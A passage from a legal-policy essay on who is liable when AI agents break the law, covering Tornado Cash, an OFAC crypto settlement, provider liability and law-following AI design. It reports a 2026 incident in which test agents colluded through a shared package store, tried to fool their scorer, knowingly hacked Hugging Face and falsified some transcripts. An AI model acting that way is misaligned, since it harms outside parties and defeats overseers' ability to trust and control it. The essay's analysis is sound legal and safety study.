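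Agency could also affect what the customer is treated as knowing, because under ordinary agency law, what an agent learns in the course of its job usually counts as known to its principal. If a provider is a customer's agent for purchasing, and an employee of the provider sees an alert about a sanctioned payee, a civil court might treat the customer as having known too, even if the customer had switched off its own logs. No court has yet applied the rule to an AI provider in this way.

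### Tornado Cash

Some software makers go further than Workday and argue that nobody controls their program at all. The main example is Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that hides the path of money on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared public ledger on which anyone can see each payment from one address to another. Tornado Cash consisted mainly of smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a request. It worked like this:

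1. A user chose a pool that accepted a fixed amount, such as 10 ether (Ethereum's currency), and the user's computer generated a long random secret.
2. The user paid in 10 ether along with a scrambled version of the secret, from which nobody could work out the original. The pool added the scrambled version to a public list.
3. Later, the user asked the pool to pay 10 ether to a fresh address. The request contained a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the sender knew the secret behind one entry on the list without revealing which entry.
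4. The request also contained a one-time code derived from the secret. The pool recorded it and refused any later request with the same code, so nobody could withdraw twice.

Everyone in a pool paid in the same amount, so an observer could not match a withdrawal to a deposit by its size. With 500 possible deposits, a random guess had a 0.2% chance of being right, though investigators could often improve those odds by looking at when payments were made. The user never handed the money to a person. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change or delete the main pools, so no one can now switch them off.

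People use mixers for legitimate reasons, such as making a donation without revealing their savings. But North Korean hackers also sent more than $455 million of stolen currency through the mixer Tornado Cash, according to the Treasury. In August 2022 OFAC put the mixer on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use it.

#### Code that nobody owns

Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions statute lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, which includes being able to keep others from using it, and nobody could keep anyone from using these pools. The Treasury's definition of property also includes contracts and services, but the court held that the pools were neither, because a smart contract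 of this kind has no second party who agrees to anything, and the code was more like a tool than work done by people. The court noted that the North Koreans could still use the pools despite the sanctions, but left that problem to Congress. OFAC lifted the sanctions in March 2025, as Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* recounts.

The ruling is persuasive about the word "property," but it is narrow. It covers only code that nobody can change, and it concerns whether the government can block that code. It does not excuse the people who wrote the code or those who use it to break the law.

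#### The developer's trial

Prosecutors had meanwhile charged Roman Storm, one of the mixer's founders. They could not argue that he controlled the pools in 2022, so they concentrated on what he and his partners still ran, especially the website most people used to reach the pools, and on the money they made. The defense replied that his work on the mixer was lawful because the mixer never took custody of users' money. A skilled hacker could also send requests straight to the pools, so changing the website might not have stopped the North Koreans.

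In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to evade sanctions. Later that month a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said in a speech that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime." Prosecutors still asked to retry Storm on both undecided charges. He has asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him, and while that motion was pending she moved the retrial to April 26, 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

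The charges against Storm depend on what he knew and on the parts of the mixer he kept running. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him, therefore overstated the risk when it warned the court that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power" to prosecute developers for what others do with their code. In 2024, a Dutch court came closer to what the group fears when it held another of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, responsible for what the mixer did, even though it ran automatically. The court sentenced him to more than five years for money laundering, and he appealed.

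### Twelve conversations with customer support

Exodus makes a digital wallet, a program that lets people hold cryptocurrency themselves and trade it through outside exchanges. It never held customers' money or processed their trades, but it earned a fee when they traded. On 254 occasions between October 2017 and January 2019, its support staff helped people who had said they were in Iran. In 12 of these cases, staff recommended using a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location, to get around exchanges' blocks on Iranians. Exodus's terms of use prohibited such customers. In December 2025 it settled with OFAC for $3,103,360, as DLA Piper's *OFAC sanctions enforcement in fintech and crypto* (2026) explains.

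About 95 percent of the base penalty came from the advice given in the 12 VPN conversations. OFAC treated these conversations as egregious and assigned each one the legal maximum of $377,700, for a total of $4,532,400. The other 242 cases added $1,000 each, bringing the base penalty to $4,774,400. OFAC then reduced it by 35 percent, partly for cooperation.

Software now answers many customer support questions. If an AI agent, rather than Exodus's staff, had recommended the VPN, Exodus would still have been strictly liable for the service to Iran. But OFAC found that the staff had acted willfully, and it could not have found willfulness in the AI agent's case unless a manager had read the chats or trained the agent to keep customers by any means. Without that finding, the penalty for the same advice could be far smaller, which is a reason to treat a provider that ignores such chats as reckless.

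### Control, design and encouragement

| Supplier | Could it stop the user? | Designed for unlawful use? | Encouraged it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokster | Not individual copies | Income grew with copying | Yes | Could be liable |
| Twitter | Yes | No | No | Not liable |
| Gun makers | Only through wholesalers | Not shown | Not shown | Not liable |
| Cox | Yes | No | No | Not liable |
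| Workday | Yes | Need not be shown | Need not be shown | Undecided |
| Storm | Not at the pools; disputed for the website | Disputed | Disputed | Convicted on one charge |
| Exodus | Could refuse support | No | Yes, 12 times | Settled |

When a supplier is accused of helping someone else break the law, courts look mainly at whether it encouraged the violation or designed its product for unlawful use. Cox won even though it could cut off any subscriber within minutes, and Grokster lost even though it had little power over individual copies. Control matters more when a rule binds the supplier directly, as discrimination law may bind Workday and sanctions law bound Exodus.

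A hosted AI agent runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can record each instruction, refuse a task or close an account. Other companies publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights, run an agent on their own computer, and retrain it to stop refusing tasks. The publisher can't see what the agent does or recall it.

In the ordered breach, the provider of a hosted purchasing agent would probably not be an accomplice unless one of its staff had seen the order and let it through. The results-only instruction would look to the provider like any other customer's. In the avoided knowledge case, much depends on how the provider marketed the option to turn off screening and logs. Presenting it as a privacy setting is harmless, but advertising "no screening, no records" to buyers in a market full of sanctioned sellers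 would look a lot like Grokster's efforts to attract Napster's users. In the unforeseen breach, the buyer meant no wrong, so the provider could not have helped a guilty user. Any claim would have to concern the provider's own carelessness, as California's suit against OpenAI does.

Someone who publishes weights has an even better defense under *Cox*, since a capable general model has many lawful uses. Releasing a version trained to evade sanctions checks would be different. Tornado Cash is a poor comparison for publishers to draw, because nobody can switch off the mixer's pools, while each downloaded model runs on a machine that someone owns or rents and can turn off. That person is the principal, and the law can treat the agent as their tool.

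### How far should provider liability go?

The best argument for wider liability is that a provider can prevent many breaches at once. A single change to a hosted agent, such as making it stop when a payee fails screening, applies to every customer's transactions, including those of customers who don't want the check. Providers are also easier to find than anonymous users and better able to pay. After *Cox*, a provider can escape liability even when it knows about a particular lawbreaker, could easily stop them, and does nothing.

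The cost of liability depends heavily on the product. If the provider had to pay a $50,000 penalty each time the buyer in our example, whose purchases each have a 0.5 percent chance of going to a sanctioned supplier, bought from one, the expected cost would be $250 per purchase (0.005 × $50,000). On a $40,000 order of machine parts, that is about 0.6 percent of the price, which a specialized purchasing service could add to its fee. A general assistant that charges $20 a month earns $240 a year from a customer, less than the expected cost of one such order. Its provider would probably ban purchases altogether or read customers' messages far more closely than most would want. Publishers of model weights could do neither, and might stop publishing.

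Broad provider liability would also give principals a new excuse, because a manager who ordered a breach could blame the provider for not blocking it. Any provider liability should therefore apply alongside the principal's, without reducing it.

A narrower duty would avoid most of these drawbacks. The law could require a company that hosts an agent to stop serving a customer for a particular kind of task once someone at the company knows, or has received a credible and specific warning, that the customer is using the agent to break a listed rule. An accusation alone should not be enough, because *Cox* involved internet connections that whole households share, and acting on a mistaken notice could cut off people who had done nothing wrong. Legislators would have to create this duty, since the Supreme Court has refused to derive a similar one from the existing law on helping others do wrong.

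After releasing a downloadable model, a publisher can no longer stop customers from misusing it, so a duty to do so makes no sense. But the publisher had full control until release. If liability depended only on present control, suppliers could escape it by giving control away, as file-sharing companies did when they abandoned the central index that Napster had used. The law could instead examine what the publisher had learned from testing the model when it decided to release it, and whether it had removed safeguards or advertised their absence.

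## Acts no one ordered and duties that do not depend on knowledge

Suppose an unforeseen breach occurs: a company takes sensible precautions, but its AI purchasing agent pays a sanctioned supplier for parts through a reseller. No manager ordered the payment or avoided finding out about it, and the AI provider didn't know about it. OFAC can still fine the company under strict liability. If the agent had also bribed a customs official to release the parts, prosecutors would have had to show that someone had a guilty mind, and nobody at the company did.

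### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill by having each agent break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack from more than a thousand transcripts. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.) It developed over a few days:

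1. OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, they found that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
2. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate any flag without solving the task. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they tried to find out how to fool it.
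3. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on the site would reveal how the scorer worked.
4. The next day, an agent discovered that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's servers hand over unrelated data. Hundreds of others copied the method, and by the afternoon agents were running their own code on the servers. About 700 took part.

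The agents' reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined mainly because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating.

OpenAI learned about a week late that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents after an internal alert. The model that mainly drove the attack was a research prototype "not intended for release," according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and the agents ran without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

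A human who did this on purpose would have committed a crime under the CFAA, the federal hacking law. The court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* held that AI agents are tools. If so, the access was presumably OpenAI's, since OpenAI was both provider and user, though nobody at OpenAI intended it.

OpenAI is still in a weaker position than the company in the unforeseen breach, because that company left its safeguards on. OpenAI found in its investigation that the agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time to work on it. These conditions resemble the results-only instruction, except that OpenAI set the impossible tasks by mistake.

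### California's suit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

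Bonta's case depends on the decisions people at OpenAI made about how to set up its tests and what to tell the public about their safety. He doesn't have to prove that anyone there wanted the break-in or knew about it. This is a sensible way to deal with an act nobody ordered, because it bases responsibility on what the people involved did.

Public nuisance is a vague standard, though. Courts developed it for things like blocked roads and polluted rivers, and it gives an AI company little idea of how secure a test must be. The state also has to show a danger to the public at large. The July attack mainly harmed one company, so the 80 other incidents may matter more to the case.

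### Agents that hire people

AI agents can also commit crimes through people who don't know they are taking part. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money." The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires freelancers online to register the company and organize its meetings. The user finds out a few weeks later and is horrified.

Websites for this kind of hiring already exist. On one of them, RentAHuman, an agent offered to pay someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. An agent could also split a crime into errands that each look as harmless as that one. In another of Krook's examples, an agent planning a terrorist attack has one person buy fertilizer, another rent storage space and a third buy tickets to a sports event.

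A worker who knows nothing of the plan is legally an innocent agent, so responsibility passes up to whoever was using the worker. In the pyramid scheme, that was an AI agent, which nobody can prosecute. The user above it only wanted to make money legally.

Krook examines five scenarios, each with four parties: the user, the AI agent, its developer and the hired worker. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds the party clearly liable in one and not liable in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected. These figures overstate the problem, because the AI agent accounts for five of the nine and punishing one guilty party per crime may be enough. The real gap is in the pyramid scheme and in a scenario where nobody can identify the user. In both, the worker may be the only person prosecutors have much chance of convicting.

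Krook warns that the police may be tempted to blame the worker, who is the easiest person to find. He also expects courts to develop a duty of reasonable care for workers, which could mean questioning an agent that wants to send them a huge sum of money. Such a duty would be fair for obviously suspicious jobs, but someone hired to buy a backpack has nothing to check. The hiring website can better prevent abuse, since it could refuse jobs from agents whose users it can't identify.

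### Barring the excuse that the AI did it

In California, defendants sued over harm caused by an AI system can no longer use the simplest excuse, that the system caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan explains in a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars this defense for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system. Schiavi called almost exactly this excuse responsibility laundering.

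AB 316 removes a defense but does not create a new claim. A plaintiff alleging negligence must still prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The law's main weakness is that a company that can no longer say "the AI acted on its own" can still say "we could not have foreseen what the AI would do." If Hugging Face sued, OpenAI could not blame its agents, but it could argue that no reasonable lab would have expected isolated agents to organize themselves through a store of software packages.

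AB 316 also helps only people who sue over harm they have suffered. It has no effect on a criminal prosecution or a federal sanctions case.

### What a company could foresee

Whether an event was foreseeable depends on how one describes it. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even if an explosion was not.

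By the same reasoning, OpenAI could foresee that a skilled hacking agent might attack something outside a weak test environment, even if it could not foresee the message board. The company in the unforeseen breach could have predicted that an agent blocked from one supplier might look for a way around the block, though not which reseller it would use. This was predictable because tests by Li and colleagues had already shown agents breaking rules to meet their targets. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents faced one failure after another. In 50 trials, the agents never replaced their original objective with a different one, even when they gave up on achieving it. The paper argues that such evidence makes it harder for companies to treat the harm their agents do as a mere accident.

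Each published incident therefore makes the next one easier to foresee. But if an incident is described generally enough, almost anything an agent does is foreseeable, and the dispute is then about how much care was reasonable. Companies will often point to what others in the industry do, much as OpenAI did in its reply to California. Courts don't have to accept this. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of two tugboats had not fitted radios that could receive storm warnings, and neither had most other owners. Judge Learned Hand still held them liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. English law is more favourable to professionals, who are generally not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts and that withstands logical scrutiny. Krook expects AI developers to rely on industry standards in this way.

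Krook also suggests adapting Britain's Animals Act. The keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for the harm it does, while the keeper of a dog is generally liable only if they knew that this dog was dangerous in a particular way. An agent that has bypassed a screening tool before would be like a dog that has bitten someone. The rule is intuitive but could discourage testing, because a company could avoid learning of its agent's dangerous tendencies by not testing it. To prevent this, the law would have to treat a company that failed to run an ordinary test as if it knew the result.

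Negligence law is also of little use against an unforeseen breach because nobody can bring a claim. A payment to a sanctioned supplier undermines government policy without injuring anyone in particular.

### Chains of agents

It is harder to show who was careless when several companies' agents work together. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent, built by company X, sends a request for a part to an agent built by company Y. Y's agent sends one part's foreign-language specifications to a translation agent built by company Z. Z's agent mistranslates the maximum load, Y's agent lists the part as suitable, and X's agent buys it. The part breaks and does $100,000 of damage to a neighboring warehouse.

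No human chose this combination of agents, because Y's agent selected Z's while it was working. Srinivasan points out that product liability law normally assumes a manufacturer chose its product's components in advance. She also objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the autonomy defense. Its wording seems broad enough to cover all of them, so the bigger difficulty may be that each can still blame the others. The neighbor might be unable to tell who is right, because agents often keep no record of what they pass to each other.

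Srinivasan therefore wants every handoff between agents to leave a record of the instructions and outputs, and every agent to have a verifiable identity that links it to its developer. She also suggests three rules for dividing liability. Suppose a court puts 20 percent of the fault on X, 30 percent on Y and 50 percent on Z, and Z is bankrupt.

| Rule | What the neighbor can collect |
|---|---|
| Each company pays its own share | $50,000 from X and Y together |
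| Joint and several liability | $100,000 from either X or Y |
| The developer of the coordinating agent is presumed responsible | $100,000 from X, unless X proves that others were to blame |

California already applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as repair costs, but the neighbor first has to prove that X or Y was at fault. The presumption works better when there are no records. It also gives X a reason to keep records and to be careful about which agents its own agent may use. But X might respond by allowing only its own agents, which would favor large providers that can supply everything.

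### Failure to prevent

British law has a type of offense that looks well suited to AI agents. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if a person associated with it pays a bribe to win business for it. Prosecutors don't have to show that any director knew. The company has a defense if it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Since September 2025, a similar offense has applied to large organizations when their associates commit fraud for the organization's benefit, with a defense if the organization had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

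The defense is hard to establish. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm, under section 7, even though its new management had discovered the bribes and reported them to the police. The firm had argued that a business of its size did not need elaborate procedures.

These offenses hold the company responsible for its precautions, which is the right approach to an act that nobody at the top ordered. But an associated person is someone who performs services for the company or on its behalf, such as an employee, an agent or a subsidiary. An AI agent performs services in the everyday sense, but it isn't a person. Even if Parliament changed that definition, prosecutors would still have to show that the associate committed bribery or fraud, and fraud requires dishonesty, which is a state of mind.

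The provider is a company, so it could be an associated person, much as Workday could be an agent of the employers that used its software. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the provider itself committed the fraud, and for that they would again need to find a dishonest human.

Parliament could extend the offense to anything an automated system does for a company that would be a crime if a person did it with the required state of mind. Section 2(b) of the US federal criminal code already uses a hypothetical person in a similar way. But a court would have to imagine the hypothetical person's thoughts. In a second experiment by Gervais and Nay, AI negotiators invented budget limits that were not in their instructions. A human who did this would know whether the figure was a bluff or a mistake, but a court would need some other way to tell the two apart in software.

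### Three replacements for a guilty mind

Ayres and Balkin (2024) describe AI programs as "risky agents without intentions" and would hold the people who use them to an objective standard, usually reasonable care. In their view, replacing a human with an AI agent should not reduce the care a company owes. This approach is simple and leaves the fault with humans. But a standard based on human employees may be too low, because a manager can leave a clerk unsupervised partly because the clerk, unlike an AI agent, fears prison. An objective standard also does not distinguish careless principals from scheming ones, so the law would still need to consider intent in the worst cases.

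Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without supposing that the agent has a mind. They propose five factors:

- how independently the system acts
- how persistently it pursues a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it
- how hard its behavior is to explain
- how risky the setting is

They point out that the law already infers human intent from behavior and attributes intent to corporations, which have no minds either. The humans and companies behind the agent would be responsible in proportion to their roles.

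The principal of a persistent and independent agent may have had the least idea of what it was doing. Gervais and Nay partly avoid this problem by confining criminal law to human choices, such as recklessly deploying a system in a dangerous field without safeguards. They would also consider endangerment offenses, which punish people for creating an unjustified risk even if no harm follows. Outside criminal law, a careful company could still be liable for an "intentional" wrong that it had tried to prevent.

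*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using an AI agent's features as evidence about the people who shaped it. The agent's goals would be evidence of their intent, its predictions evidence of their foresight, and its safeguards evidence of their care. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it creates other agents that copy vast amounts of copyrighted material. A court would examine what CreatorBot's developer had trained it to pursue. Rewarding it for getting past copyright protection would be evidence of intent, while telling it to maximize engagement "at all costs" might be evidence of recklessness or negligence.

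This is the most practical of the proposals, because lawyers can demand training records and logs in a lawsuit. But an agent's goals are less reliable evidence than Mukherjee and Chang assume. They describe goal-directedness as the "encoded, operational will" of an agent's creators, yet OpenAI's agents put enormous effort into fooling a scorer that OpenAI wanted them to satisfy honestly. The foresight test is also too broad, because it would count risks that appear in a model's training data as known to its developer, and that data can include much of the public internet.

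| Proposal | How it would treat the unforeseen breach |
|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | The company is probably not at fault, because it gave a lawful instruction, screened payees and began with smaller orders |
| Gervais and Nay | The agent's switch to a reseller after the rejection looks intentional, which counts against the company in a civil case |
| Mukherjee and Chang | The switch is evidence of foresight, but the company's safeguards are evidence of care |

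An Australian case suggests that courts can find a corporate state of mind without examining the machine. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a college had removed safeguards from its enrollment process, and students ended up with debts for courses they never took. The High Court held that the college had acted unconscionably. Krook cites the case in support of "systems intentionality," the theory that a company's systems and policies reveal its intentions. The theory would readily apply to a company that switches off its screening tool. It could also apply to OpenAI if California proves its allegation that the company deliberately left out safeguards during testing. It would not apply to the company in the unforeseen breach, because that company designed its system to obey the law.

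### Agents that refuse

All these rules apply after the damage is done. To prevent it, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that agents used in high-stakes settings should be designed to refuse illegal orders. They worry most about government, where a lawless "AI henchman" would carry out an order that a human official may refuse. Agent design matters most there because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from being sued afterward, which leaves liability rules at their weakest.

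O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties on the agents themselves, as well as requiring companies to design agents that obey them. Since nobody can punish an agent, the duty on companies would be the part that courts could enforce. For a purchasing agent, it might work like this:

1. Before each payment, the agent checks the planned transaction against the laws that apply to it.
2. If the payment is clearly illegal, the agent refuses and records the reason.
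3. If the law is unclear, the agent stops and asks a named person.
4. The provider tests the agent on tasks where breaking the law would pay off, both before release and after each update.

Older proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current AI systems can read the laws themselves, and they expect future agents to keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. But an agent must also give the law priority over its task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that they were doing something wrong and did it anyway. Claude Opus 4.7's clean record in the tests by Li and colleagues suggests that training can get agents to put the law first, at least on tasks of that kind.

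In the case of the unforeseen breach, a law-following agent would have to recognize that ordering from the reseller meant buying indirectly from the supplier it had just rejected. It would then not place the order, and there would be no breach for anyone to answer for.

#### Who decides what the law is?

Judges often disagree about the law, and lawyers still argue about whether the two appeals courts in the Cendyn cases applied different rules. An agent that refuses whenever any court might object would stop people from doing many lawful things. If it always chose the reading that suits its principal, it would help with wrongdoing whenever it could find a legal argument for it. In practice, the provider would choose between these policies, and its choice would apply to millions of users who could not appeal.

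The agent would do better to refuse only clear violations and refer doubtful cases to a human. Referring them would also make responsibility laundering harder. Once the agent tells a manager, as a clerk might have, "This reseller may be a front for a listed company," a manager who approves the payment has the awareness that recklessness requires and may well meet the test for knowledge.

Referring doubtful cases to a human works less well in government, because that human may be the official who wants the unlawful act. An agent that has to accept the official's view of the law offers little protection. But if it can overrule officials on questions that no court has settled, a company's training decisions in effect become a check on an elected government. An independent lawyer or a court could decide some cases, but many decisions have to be made within minutes, which is too fast for either.

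### Careful design or careful paperwork?

Whether companies build such agents depends partly on what the law rewards. Suppose a company expects to owe $200,000 a year in penalties if the authorities discover all of its agent's breaches. It can buy a $5,000 compliance manual that changes nothing, or spend $50,000 a year on a redesign that halves the number of breaches.

| Rule | Do nothing | Manual only | Redesign only |
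|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, all breaches discovered | $200,000 | $205,000 | $150,000 |
| Strict liability, one in ten discovered | $20,000 | $25,000 | $60,000 |
| Full defense for written procedures, all discovered | $200,000 | $5,000 | $150,000 |
| Full defense for good test results, all discovered | $200,000 | $205,000 | $50,000 |

Under strict liability, redesigning the agent is the company's cheapest option if the authorities discover every breach. If they discover only one in ten, doing nothing is cheapest unless penalties are more than five times as high. A defense for companies that have written procedures is the worst rule here, because the company pays for the procedures and leaves the agent unchanged.

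Real courts are harder to satisfy, as the Skansen case shows. But a jury can more easily judge whether a company trained its staff than whether it trained its model well, so documents may count for too much. A defense based on the agent's performance in tests would be better. A regulator or an independent auditor could give the agent a few hundred test purchases in which the cheapest supplier is sanctioned, and count how often it pays that supplier.

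Companies might then train their agents to pass the test, just as OpenAI's agents concentrated on the scorer. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. An auditor would therefore need to vary the tasks without warning, compare the results with the agent's real purchases, and keep the records where the agent cannot change them.
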